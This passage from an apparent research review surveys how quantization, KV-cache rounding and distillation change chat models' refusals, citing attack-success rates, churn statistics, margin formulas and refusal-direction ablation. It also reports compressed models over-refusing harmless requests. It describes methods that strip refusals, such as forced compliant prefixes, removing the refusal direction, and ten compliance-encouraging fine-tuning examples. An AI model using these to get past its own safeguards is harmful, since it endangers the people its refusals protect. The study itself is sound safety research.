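The four features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly refusals spread over the openings, and their average length. Each $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all copies, and the weight $w_i$ reflects how closely that feature tracked lost refusals. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, giving an index of 0.43. A cut-off of 0.10 cleared 23 of the 45 copies and flagged all ten in the table. The weights and the cut-off came from the same 45 copies, so the index will probably do worse on others. Refitting the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cut-off stayed fixed.

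Two other studies found little harm at 4 bits. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families. With 4-bit AWQ, the share of successful attacks stayed level or fell in seven models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest at full precision, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

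In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent 313 forbidden requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using another 4-bit format. The four models with ordinary safety training all refused slightly more at 4 bits, by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and their refusal rates on harmless requests changed by at most one point. The researchers also read the models' internal activity just before the reply began and measured how often a dangerous request gave a stronger danger signal than a harmless one. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, this rate fell from 89.5% to 85.4% at 4 bits, yet the model refused as many dangerous requests as before.

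### Answers that change anyway

Refusals vary even without compression, so a request that the original refused and the copy answers is not clear evidence of damage. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words. For 18–28% of the prompts, a model refused under some combinations and complied under others. Quantization similarly changes individual answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that, across 50 quantized models, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same.

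One therefore has to separate two quantities. Suppose that on $b$ of $n$ prompts only the original complies, and on $c$ prompts only the copy does. Then

$$\text{shift}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{churn}=\frac{b+c}{n}.$$

Churn is the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction, and the shift is what remains after changes in opposite directions cancel.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B as a control, because they predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Running an original twice produced identical text. The 8-bit copies matched the original's reply word for word on only 8%, 35% and 7% of prompts, respectively, and the judged outcome changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0%. But the rate of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage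 points, and all three intervals included zero. Many replies in this test were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a tiny disturbance can change the outcome in either direction.

At 4 bits, churn rose to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. When this many answers change, chance alone can move the refusal rate slightly. Kadadekar's changes in refusal are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests a test of about 220 prompts. With 18% churn, the standard error of a shift on that many prompts is about 3 points. The 11-point fall at the bottom of the table is nearly four times as large, so churn alone is unlikely to explain it.

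### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested refusal in two ways. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue that reply. This measures how easily refusal fails once the model's reply has begun to comply. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself, as it would in ordinary use.

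With a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On 68 requests only the copy did so, and on 33 only the original did, a shift of $(68-33)/562$, or 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Based on human labels, the shift was much larger, at 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models without seeing which reply came from the copy.

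The two figures differ mainly because every reply stopped at 128 tokens. Many opened with something like a refusal and had just started to comply when they reached that limit. The judge tended to count only replies that contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted those that had clearly begun to deliver it. The evidence for the direction of the shift is good, but the size of the shift depends on how one counts unfinished replies.

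Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern. Its 4-bit copy showed no shift with a forced start, but with a free start its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from the original's 45.0% to 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 8-bit copy showed no such change. The 4-bit copy had apparently become more sensitive to the jailbreak style, not better at recognising harm. Its refusals of harmless requests written in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests stayed at about 17%. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, so its result is less secure than the main one.

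Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy had complied 10 points more often, but on the 400 new prompts the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Many audits of quantized models use a few hundred prompts and never repeat the test on new ones.

General damage doesn't explain these results. Kaya measured it by how well each copy predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. Of the three 4-bit copies, the Llama copy had the least damage but the largest free-start shift. A different 4-bit format, MXFP4, did the most damage in every model but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour unchanged.

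### The same bits, a different error

A 4-bit copy is the original model plus a rounding error. Perhaps any error of that size would make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so. To test this, Kaya made full-precision models with artificial errors. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is $W+E$, and changing $a$ in $W+aE$ scales the error. Setting $a=-1$ reverses the error's sign but keeps its size and pattern. Six other models had random errors of the same size. Kaya made three by shuffling the real error within small groups of weights and three by replacing it with Gaussian noise.

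| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: shift towards compliance (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: shift towards compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, added at full precision ($a=1$) | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error ($a=\tfrac12$) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error ($a=2$) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error ($a=-1$) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
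| Random errors of equal size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Both mirrored models moved in the opposite direction to their real copies. Neither shift was significant by itself, since the intervals just reached zero, but each mirrored model differed clearly from its real copy. The shifts from random errors averaged close to zero, but for Llama the six individual shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The shuffled errors alone averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift, so some feature that survives shuffling may matter, but six random errors per model are too few to tell.

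A linear approximation captures most of this pattern. If $g$ lists how strongly each weight affects the compliance rate, then

$$\text{shift}\approx a\sum_j g_jE_j.$$

The shift is proportional to the rounding error $E$ and changes direction when the error is reversed, so random errors cancel out on average. Removing one bit roughly doubles the size of $E$, and therefore the typical size of the shift, but doesn't determine whether the model refuses more or less.

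Rate-distortion theory concerns the loss that no copy of a given size can avoid. A loss that reverses when the quantization error changes sign is not unavoidable in this sense. The part of a shift that stays the same is a better candidate. This part, the average of the real and mirrored shifts, is +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −3.3 points (towards more refusal) for Llama. Neither is clearly different from zero. In the simplest approximation, this part grows with the square of the error, so it could matter much more at 2 or 3 bits.

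The mirrored models aren't compressed files, but real compressed files with equal bit budgets also shifted compliance by different amounts. Kaya made three copies of Llama-3.2-3B at 4.50 bits per weight. Default rounding shifted compliance by −10.3 points, GPTQ by −5.2 and AWQ by +1.0, which is indistinguishable from no change. For Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ reproduced the default copy's shift, at +4.8 points, but two formats at 5.00 bits shifted compliance by +4.1 and −1.2. The −1.2 came from llama.cpp's common 4-bit format and was not significantly different from zero.

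Since one copy keeps the original's refusal rate at 4.5 bits per weight, the change in the default copy of Llama was not caused by having too few bits. A copy can also keep the same refusal rate while responding differently to individual prompts. The llama.cpp files showed no net shift in refusal rate, but the outcome still changed on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama.

Quantization methods have far more similar effects on ordinary text than on refusal. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors, so the methods tend to do badly on the same passages. A passage can be fragile under almost any rounding error, but whether refusals become more or less common depends on the particular error.

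Kaya and Kadadekar both looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity, where refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every copy tested, including those that had stopped refusing. In Kaya's study, the real errors moved the models along it as expected, towards compliance for Qwen2.5-3B and slightly towards refusal for Llama. But they caused the same shifts in settings where behaviour didn't change, so a shift along this direction doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour.

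These results come from two models of 3 billion weights each, with one copy per format. Except for Qwen2.5-3B's forced start, the shifts in the table depend only on an automatic judge, which missed many harmful replies where Kaya could check it.

### Fewer bits and different training text

If errors grow as bits fall, losses should become more common at very low precision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, a study that also proposes a repair method, measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests after quantization to four bit widths:

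| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

Compliance with harmful requests rises under every method as the number of bits falls, most steeply below 4 bits, which is the clearest support for a bit limit in the quantization experiments. But methods differ greatly at the same number of bits. QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of the rounded model, already complied with 41.7% of harmful requests at 8 bits, and going to 4 bits added only 0.6 percentage points. Most of its loss of refusal at 4 bits must therefore have another cause, probably the additional training.

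AQLM and LLM-QAT also adjust the model on some text, which in this table was harmless chat. Chen and colleagues then replaced the chat with ten examples that paired harmless instructions with replies encouraging the model to comply with anything. With AQLM, compliance rose from 18.5% to 75.5% at 4 bits and from 17.1% to 73.3% at 8 bits. The ten examples had a far larger effect than halving the number of bits, which raised compliance by only 1.4 percentage points when the text was harmless chat.

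The AWQ results are harder to interpret. Under six settings for sampling replies, the unquantized Llama model complied with between 18.2% and 29.8% of harmful requests. The 8-bit copy complied 3.4 to 15.9 percentage points more often than the original under the same setting, and the 4-bit copy only 0.9 to 3.3 points more often than the 8-bit one. An 8-bit rounding error is about a sixteenth the size of a 4-bit error, so if rounding caused the rise in compliance, nearly all of it should have appeared between the 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Kaya's and Kadadekar's 8-bit copies also showed hardly any change in refusal. Much of the rise seems more likely to come from some other difference between the original and the AWQ copies, such as the software that ran them.

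### Refusal under a rounded attention cache

A model can stop refusing some requests even when its weights are unchanged. In every layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it reads again for each new token. This key-value (KV) cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so engineers often round its numbers to fewer bits.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the caches of 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured the share of the original's refusals that turned into compliance:

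$$\frac{\text{harmful requests that the original refuses and the rounded model answers}}{\text{harmful requests that the original refuses}}.$$

This measure counts lost refusals but not new ones, so it rises above zero even when new refusals offset the lost ones. That effect seems small on the plainly worded requests in the main test, where quantizing the cache to 8 bits with evenly spaced levels removed only 0.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals.

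At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%, about four refusals out of 484. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but it had already stopped working in general at 6 bits, where its perplexity was 1,803 times the original's and its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Of the four, only Mistral fits the pattern of losing refusals while keeping ordinary ability. Size delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, held up at 4 bits, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

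The number of bits alone doesn't predict how many refusals a model loses. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals when quantized to one common 8-bit format, 7.1% with another, and 0.2% with a third whose values are evenly spaced. The first two are floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to cover a wide range of magnitudes, leaving fewer for precision.

Xu and colleagues trace many of the losses to shared scales. Suppose one channel of the cache ranges over 150 units, another ranges over 5, and both use the same 16 evenly spaced levels. The levels are 10 units apart, so nearly everything in the second channel rounds to one or two values. If the signal for refusal is in such a channel, it disappears even though the average error stays small. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale adds only about 3% to the memory. In Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, this reduced the loss from about 92%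 to 2.7%. The original cache therefore had enough bits to preserve refusal, or very nearly enough, but the shared scales used them inefficiently.

The best remedy depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, using separate scales hardly helped. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and took 7% more memory. Since this model had broken down in general, the protected layers probably matter for much more than refusal.

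At 2 bits, models also began to refuse harmless requests. Yi-1.5-9B's over-refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before quantization. The model had largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than becoming generally more permissive or more cautious.

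## What predicts a lost refusal: weak margins and the cost of describing the rule

Some quantized models both refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Neither the number of bits nor the rarity of refusals explains this. Two other properties may better predict which refusals a copy loses: the margin by which the original model favoured refusing over answering, and how much information it takes to describe the behaviour.

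### Margins and noise

A decision margin puts a number on firmness. For refusals, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log p(\text{helpful reply}\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the request and each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to one particular reply. The margin is positive if the model favours refusing. Compression adds an error to it, and a refusal turns into an answer when the error is negative and larger than the margin. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, a decision with margin $m$ changes with probability

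$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Margin in units of noise, $m/s$ | Probability that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% |

The same rounding method always turns a given model into the same copy, so rounding isn't random. The bell curve describes how the error varies from one request to another.

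The formula doesn't include how often a behaviour comes up, so a copy can keep a rare behaviour more reliably than a common one. Suppose one kind of dangerous request makes up one input in 10,000, and the model refuses it with a margin of four noise units. A copy would lose about 3 of every 100,000 such refusals. If another decision comes up in every tenth conversation but has a margin of half a noise unit, the copy will decide differently 31% of the time.

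Frequency may still matter indirectly. A model may have narrow margins on kinds of input that were rare in its training, and a quantizer whose calibration text contains no harmful requests may make larger errors on them, which raises $s$. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) found a large difference of this kind in a 421-million-weight model that picks one of several given options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on the kinds of question it was trained on, but 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where it had done little better than chance before rounding.

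The formula also gives the total number of changes. Let $\rho$ be the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of decisions per unit of margin. Adding up the probabilities gives

$$\text{share of decisions that change}\approx\rho\int_0^\infty\Phi\!\left(-\frac ms\right)dm=\frac{\rho s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,\rho s.$$

So the number of changes depends on how many decisions are near-ties, and it roughly doubles with each bit removed, as long as the noise stays small compared with the spread of margins. Felicio (2026) derives an equivalent formula in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* and compares 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models with their originals. In that study, a decision is the choice of the most likely next token. For each model and type of text, the share of changed decisions grew roughly as the square root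 of the KL divergence, because a small error shifts margins in proportion to its size but raises KL in proportion to its square. Halving the number of changed decisions therefore requires cutting the KL divergence to about a quarter.

### Which decisions changed

Reward models offer an unusually clean test. A reward model scores replies, for example to pick the best of several, and the difference between two scores is its margin. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to 4 bits, using up to four methods for each. They defined $s$ as the standard deviation of the change in margin. Across 30 combinations of model and method, 88.9% to 100% of the decisions that changed had original margins below $2s$.

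Finding most changes among decisions with narrow margins is less informative when most decisions have narrow margins. With one common 4-bit format, 14.6% of the largest model's comparisons had margins within two noise units, and these included 97.6% of the changes. For the smallest model, the figures were 64.1% and 95.6%, so nearly two thirds of its decisions were at risk. Small models are more fragile because their margins are narrower relative to the noise, which matters for anyone who distils a model and then quantizes the student.

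More accurate rounding doesn't always preserve more decisions. On a reward model with 1 billion weights, GPTQ cut the error in layer outputs to about a third of what plain rounding produced, yet it changed 9.2% of decisions, compared with 7.0% for plain rounding. GPTQ's objective doesn't account for margins, so it can reduce the total error and still leave more of it where decisions are close.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied two models from Cloudflare that answer questions by choosing from a fixed list, such as which of 77 intentions a bank customer has. They measured firmness by the probability that the original gave to its chosen answer. In the 9-billion-weight model this was below 0.7 on 16.3% of 31,275 questions, and in the 27-billion-weight model on 17.7%. These uncertain questions accounted for most of the changes:

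| Copy | Share of changed decisions that were uncertain, 9B model | Same, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, 8-bit | 100% | 99% |
| FP8, 8-bit | 98% | 97% |
| llama.cpp, 4-bit | 90% | 89% |
| NVFP4, 4-bit | 86% | 79% |

By these figures, the NVFP4 copy of the smaller model changed about 24% of the uncertain decisions and less than 1% of the rest. It also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the original was at least 90% sure. The larger model's copy changed 28 of 19,233 such answers.

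One of their tests resembles refusal, because the model had to either identify what a user wanted or mark the request as out of scope. The 4-bit copies changed 2.0% to 2.6% of decisions on out-of-scope requests, about ten times the 0.2% for ordinary ones. But some changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so the copies recognised out-of-scope requests about as often as the original did. A model's margin may well be smaller for "none of these" than for a definite answer, since out-of-scope requests have little in common.

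### Limits of the margin model

Margins are better at ranking decisions by risk than at predicting how many will change. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged decision, the changed one had the smaller margin about 93% of the time on the reward models' main benchmark, and 91% of the time in Khan and Tiwari's test of 4-bit rounding. But the bell-curve formula predicted too many changes in all 30 reward-model combinations, typically by 20–45%. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, tested a similar score on systems that look up stored items resembling a query. Among the fifth of decisions with the narrowest margins, the score exceeded the actual share of changed rankings by 25 percentage points on average.

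Shewale and colleagues do not explain the excess. Part of it may arise because the errors had heavier tails than a bell curve. If they followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, about 11% fewer decisions would change, which would close only part of the gap. Counting changes on a sample is more accurate than using the formula. With 200 calibration problems, reusing the measured rate of change gave an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the formula.

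The formula instead predicts too few changes when language models act as judges, reading two replies and writing "A" or "B" for the better one. For Qwen2.5-3B with plain 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would change, and 37.6% did. Some of the changed verdicts had margins of three to five noise units, where almost none would change if the noise followed a bell curve. This failure matters most for refusals, which are also text that a language model writes rather than scores from a reward model.

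A refusal depends on a series of token choices. When Xu and colleagues rounded the attention cache of Qwen2.5-7B, its replies always differed from the original's from the first token. In Mistral-7B, the first difference came anywhere from the 1st to the 31st token, so a margin measured at the opening words would miss many of Mistral's changes.

How well margins predict changed decisions also depends on the type of compression. Khan and Tiwari fitted a straight line to how margins changed and used it to predict the share of changed decisions on new items. The prediction was within 1.1 percentage points for rounding, but up to 9.0 points off for deleting layers and other kinds of pruning.

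Errors centred on zero also cannot change more than half of any group of yes-or-no decisions, however large the errors become. Yet Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% of its refusals under a 2-bit cache. A collapse like that requires a systematic push towards compliance. With a push of size $b$, the probability of losing a refusal becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-m}{s}\right).$$

If every refusal had a margin of two noise units, a push of 3.4 units would remove 92% of them. Kaya's experiments with mirrored rounding errors point to such a push in weight quantization, and Khan and Tiwari also found that compression shifted margins by a constant amount instead of shrinking them in proportion. The margin then predicts which refusals will go first, but one also needs to know $b$, which varies between copies.

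Noise alone can cause smaller losses of refusals, without a systematic shift toward answering. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and every margin, in either direction, is one noise unit. The copy will lose about 15 refusals and gain fewer than one, because it has 95 to lose and only five to gain. On harmless requests, which the model nearly always answers, the same noise adds refusals.

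Evidence that margins matter for refusal itself is more limited. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tries to correct models that fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data. In all three models tested, the requests that the correction failed to fix were on average closer to the decision threshold than those it fixed. That study didn't involve compression. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tests quantized AI agents that call software tools, and reports that only 0.18% of the failures after quantization were of a new kind. Quantization mostly made the agents repeat mistakes that the originals made occasionally. If refusals behave the same way, the ones at risk are those that the original model gives only some of the time, as on the unstable prompts in Larsen's study.

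Xu and colleagues argue that noise disrupts refusals more easily than most other model behaviours. Refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal activity, and they suppose that these directions carry only a hundredth to a thousandth of the average energy per dimension. Energy is proportional to the square of the signal, so $m/s$ would be about 10 to 30 times smaller than for an average direction. This would explain why Mistral-7B lost refusals while its perplexity hardly changed, but they chose the numbers to fit that result.

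Sathyanarayanan and Xu's regression on rare facts is evidence against margins as a general explanation, because adding the original model's confidence barely improved the regression. Confidence isn't exactly a margin, but it measures much the same thing.

A copy's margins may also shrink without changing any of its decisions. *HiFA4* (2026) compared versions of a model that ran part of its computation in 4 bits, and looked only at questions that every version answered correctly. Direct 4-bit rounding still narrowed the margins noticeably. A copy that passes an ordinary refusal test may likewise have narrower margins, leaving it more likely to comply when someone words a harmful request more cleverly.

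### Refusal as a short rule

Rate-distortion theory suggests that whether a small model keeps a rule also depends on how many bits the rule takes and how many inputs it covers. A rule that takes few bits and covers many inputs is a good use of limited capacity even if each input is rare, as in the example of 500 behaviours that shared one rule. Several findings suggest that refusal in ordinary chat models is such a rule.

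The best known is that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls much of its refusing. Arditi and colleagues discovered this in 2024, and Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the procedure on compressed models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged its activity for each group. The difference between the two averages is the candidate direction $r$. To test whether the model needs it, they removed it from the activity $x$ at every layer,

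$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, and the model answered many more harmful requests. When they added $r$ while the model read harmless instructions, it refused them.

Both tests worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after quantization and after pruning, even in copies that had become much less safe. Removing the smallest half of Llama-2's weights raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 16% to 60%, but the copy still had a working refusal direction. Pruning usually changed the layer or token position where the direction was easiest to find, while quantization did not. This agrees with Kadadekar's measurements. The less safe copies seem to have kept the ability to refuse but lost the link between a harmful request and the refusal direction.

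In both Llama models, the refusal direction consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A 7-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 28 billion bits, over 400,000 times as many. But a model also has to activate the direction for the right requests, and estimates of how much that requires differ. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, cite work that found several refusal directions instead of one, and a pruning study that estimated that about 3% of weights are critical to safety, which would be 210 million in a 7-billion-weight model.

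Refusals also use repetitive wording. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the words "I can't" account for about 88% of refusals, according to *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

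Zhang and colleagues also tested how quickly a model learns such a formula. They trained it on harmless and harmful instructions, and gave every harmful one the same reply. Within about 100 training steps, the model produced that reply almost word for word, even for harmful instructions it hadn't seen. It learned an unrelated but fluent sentence just as fast. Replies that explained what was wrong with each request never became so uniform.

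Before training, the model's loss on the fixed refusal was 6.74 nats per token, or about 9.7 bits. At that rate, a ten-token refusal takes about 97 bits to specify, and this is needed only once because the same refusal is used for every request. The rapid spread to new instructions suggests that the model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, and needed to learn little more than to refuse them.

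A short description doesn't make a behaviour durable. Zhang and colleagues taught Mistral-7B to refuse with 1,000 harmful examples among 9,000 harmless ones, then trained it on 10,000 more harmless instructions. After the second round, the share of harmful replies rose from 24% to 87% if the model had learned fixed refusals, and from 11% to 70% if it had learned to explain the harm. They conclude that formulaic refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. But here further training caused the forgetting, with each step moving the weights towards answering. Quantization doesn't train the model to answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a copy with too few bits would lose the fixed refusals.

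### Where to draw the line

Deciding which requests to refuse may take far more information than the refusal itself. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, and a dangerous request can be worded like homework. Suppose a simple rule sorts a million kinds of request correctly except for 1%, and these exceptions follow no pattern. By the entropy formula $h$ from the right-or-wrong example, listing them takes

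$$1{,}000{,}000\times h(0.01)\approx 81{,}000\ \text{bits},$$

over 800 times as many as the ten-token refusal. Each exception costs about 8 bits and is useful only when that one kind of request comes up, while the formula is useful in every refusal. A copy that spends its bits by average use would therefore keep the formula and the simple rule, and drop the exceptions.

This suggests the hypothesis that a copy with too few bits may keep its refusal phrases but lose the edge cases. Nobody seems to have measured how many bits the refusal boundary takes in a real model, so the evidence is indirect.

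In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct so that one explicit bit decides whether it refuses. They tested it on 250 safe requests, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. When they set the bit to "refuse", the model refused everything. When they set it to "help", the model answered 95.2% of the safe requests and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, much like the original. When the model had to set the bit itself, it refused 99.5% of the unsafe requests but answered only about 32% of the safe ones. One bit per request was enough to control the response, but setting it correctly was harder. The result doesn't measure how much capacity either task needs, because better training data might have helped as much as more capacity.

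Weight transplants gave similar results. Zong and colleagues took pairs of models with the same structure, one trained for safety and one not, and copied weights from the first into the second. They tested requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair, copying all the MLP weights, which process each token separately, restored 19 of 30 refusals of harmful requests, while copying the attention weights restored 5. But copying the MLP weights also transferred 11 of 30 mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In the other pair, copying the MLP weights restored 21 of 30 refusals of harmful requests and transferred no mistaken ones, although only five harmless requests were available for that test.

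A model can also remain able to refuse while the trigger for refusal fails. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested a method that shortens the prompt without changing the weights. The shortened prompts kept their meaning, but activity along the refusal direction collapsed, and the model represented harmful requests much like ones it would answer.

Quantization experiments partly fit the hypothesis. Yi-1.5-9B with a 2-bit cache over-refused, as one would expect if it had lost the exceptions, but it also answered many plainly unsafe requests, so it had lost more than the exceptions. Kadadekar's worst copies are more direct evidence against the hypothesis, because their refusals were worded more variously, which means the phrases had degraded too.

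Even if the boundary takes many more bits to describe than the phrase, it may use little of the model's capacity. Its 81,000 bits are about 0.004% of what a student with 1 billion weights can hold. The boundary would need to be thousands of times more complex than in this example to take up a noticeable share.

Both predictors imply that most changes will occur among borderline requests, but they differ on the direction. Noise should turn some borderline refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. A copy that has lost its exceptions should apply only the simple rule, and so consistently refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous and answer dangerous ones that sound harmless. At 4 bits, the changes in Blagojevich and Sunderland's out-of-scope test went both ways, as did much of the churn that Kaya measured, which fits noise better than lost exceptions.

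## Experiments on distillation: what students inherit and what they lose

Training a student by distillation can push many of its decisions in the same direction, whereas rounding a model's weights nudges decisions in both directions. A student may therefore lose a behaviour even when it has ample capacity to keep it. The training objective accounts for part of this push and influences which behaviours the student loses when it cannot match its teacher.

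### Covering both modes or choosing one

Forward KL, the usual distillation objective, weights each token by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL weights it by the student's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)=\sum_v\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) points out that small students usually can't do this. When they can't, training on one measure leads to a different compromise than training on the other.

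Suppose a teacher produces single numbers. Half of them cluster around −4 and half around +4, and each cluster is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The student can produce only one bell curve. It could stretch over both clusters or settle on one:

| Student's bell curve | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Centre +4, standard deviation 1 | 22.1 | 1.0 |

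Forward KL favours the wide curve, because a student that settles on one cluster gives almost no probability to half of what the teacher produces. But 37% of the wide curve's numbers fall between −2 and +2, compared with 2% of the teacher's. Reverse KL favours the single cluster, so the student loses the other one. Reverse KL averages only over what the student produces, and the teacher produces those numbers at half the density, so the divergence is one bit.

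However, forward KL doesn't protect every rare mode. It stretches a single curve to cover a cluster that holds half of the teacher's numbers, but if the cluster at −4 held only 1%, it would barely move the curve. The best fit would have its centre at 3.92 and a standard deviation of 1.28, and its density at −4 would be less than a millionth of the teacher's.

The two objectives also differ in how well they can bring back something the student has already dropped. Under forward KL, the gradient on a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Under reverse KL it is

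$$\pi_S(v)\left(\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)\right),$$

and the factor in front makes it tiny when the student's probability is tiny. If the teacher gives a token 1% and the student one in a million, reverse KL pushes the token up about a thousand times more weakly than forward KL. In Luong and colleagues' experiments, students trained with reverse KL matched reference answers better but wrote less varied text. On a measure of how many word pairs are distinct, they scored 0.600, compared with 0.755 under forward KL. Their average confidence was 0.91, higher than the teacher's own, while forward KL gave 0.75.

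### Sharper teachers and narrower students

When a student learns from text the teacher wrote, how engineers sample that text also matters. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured this with two scores. Precision is the average log-probability that the original distribution assigns to the student's outputs. Recall is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the original's outputs, so it drops when the student fails to cover part of the original distribution. Both scores are negative here, and higher is better.

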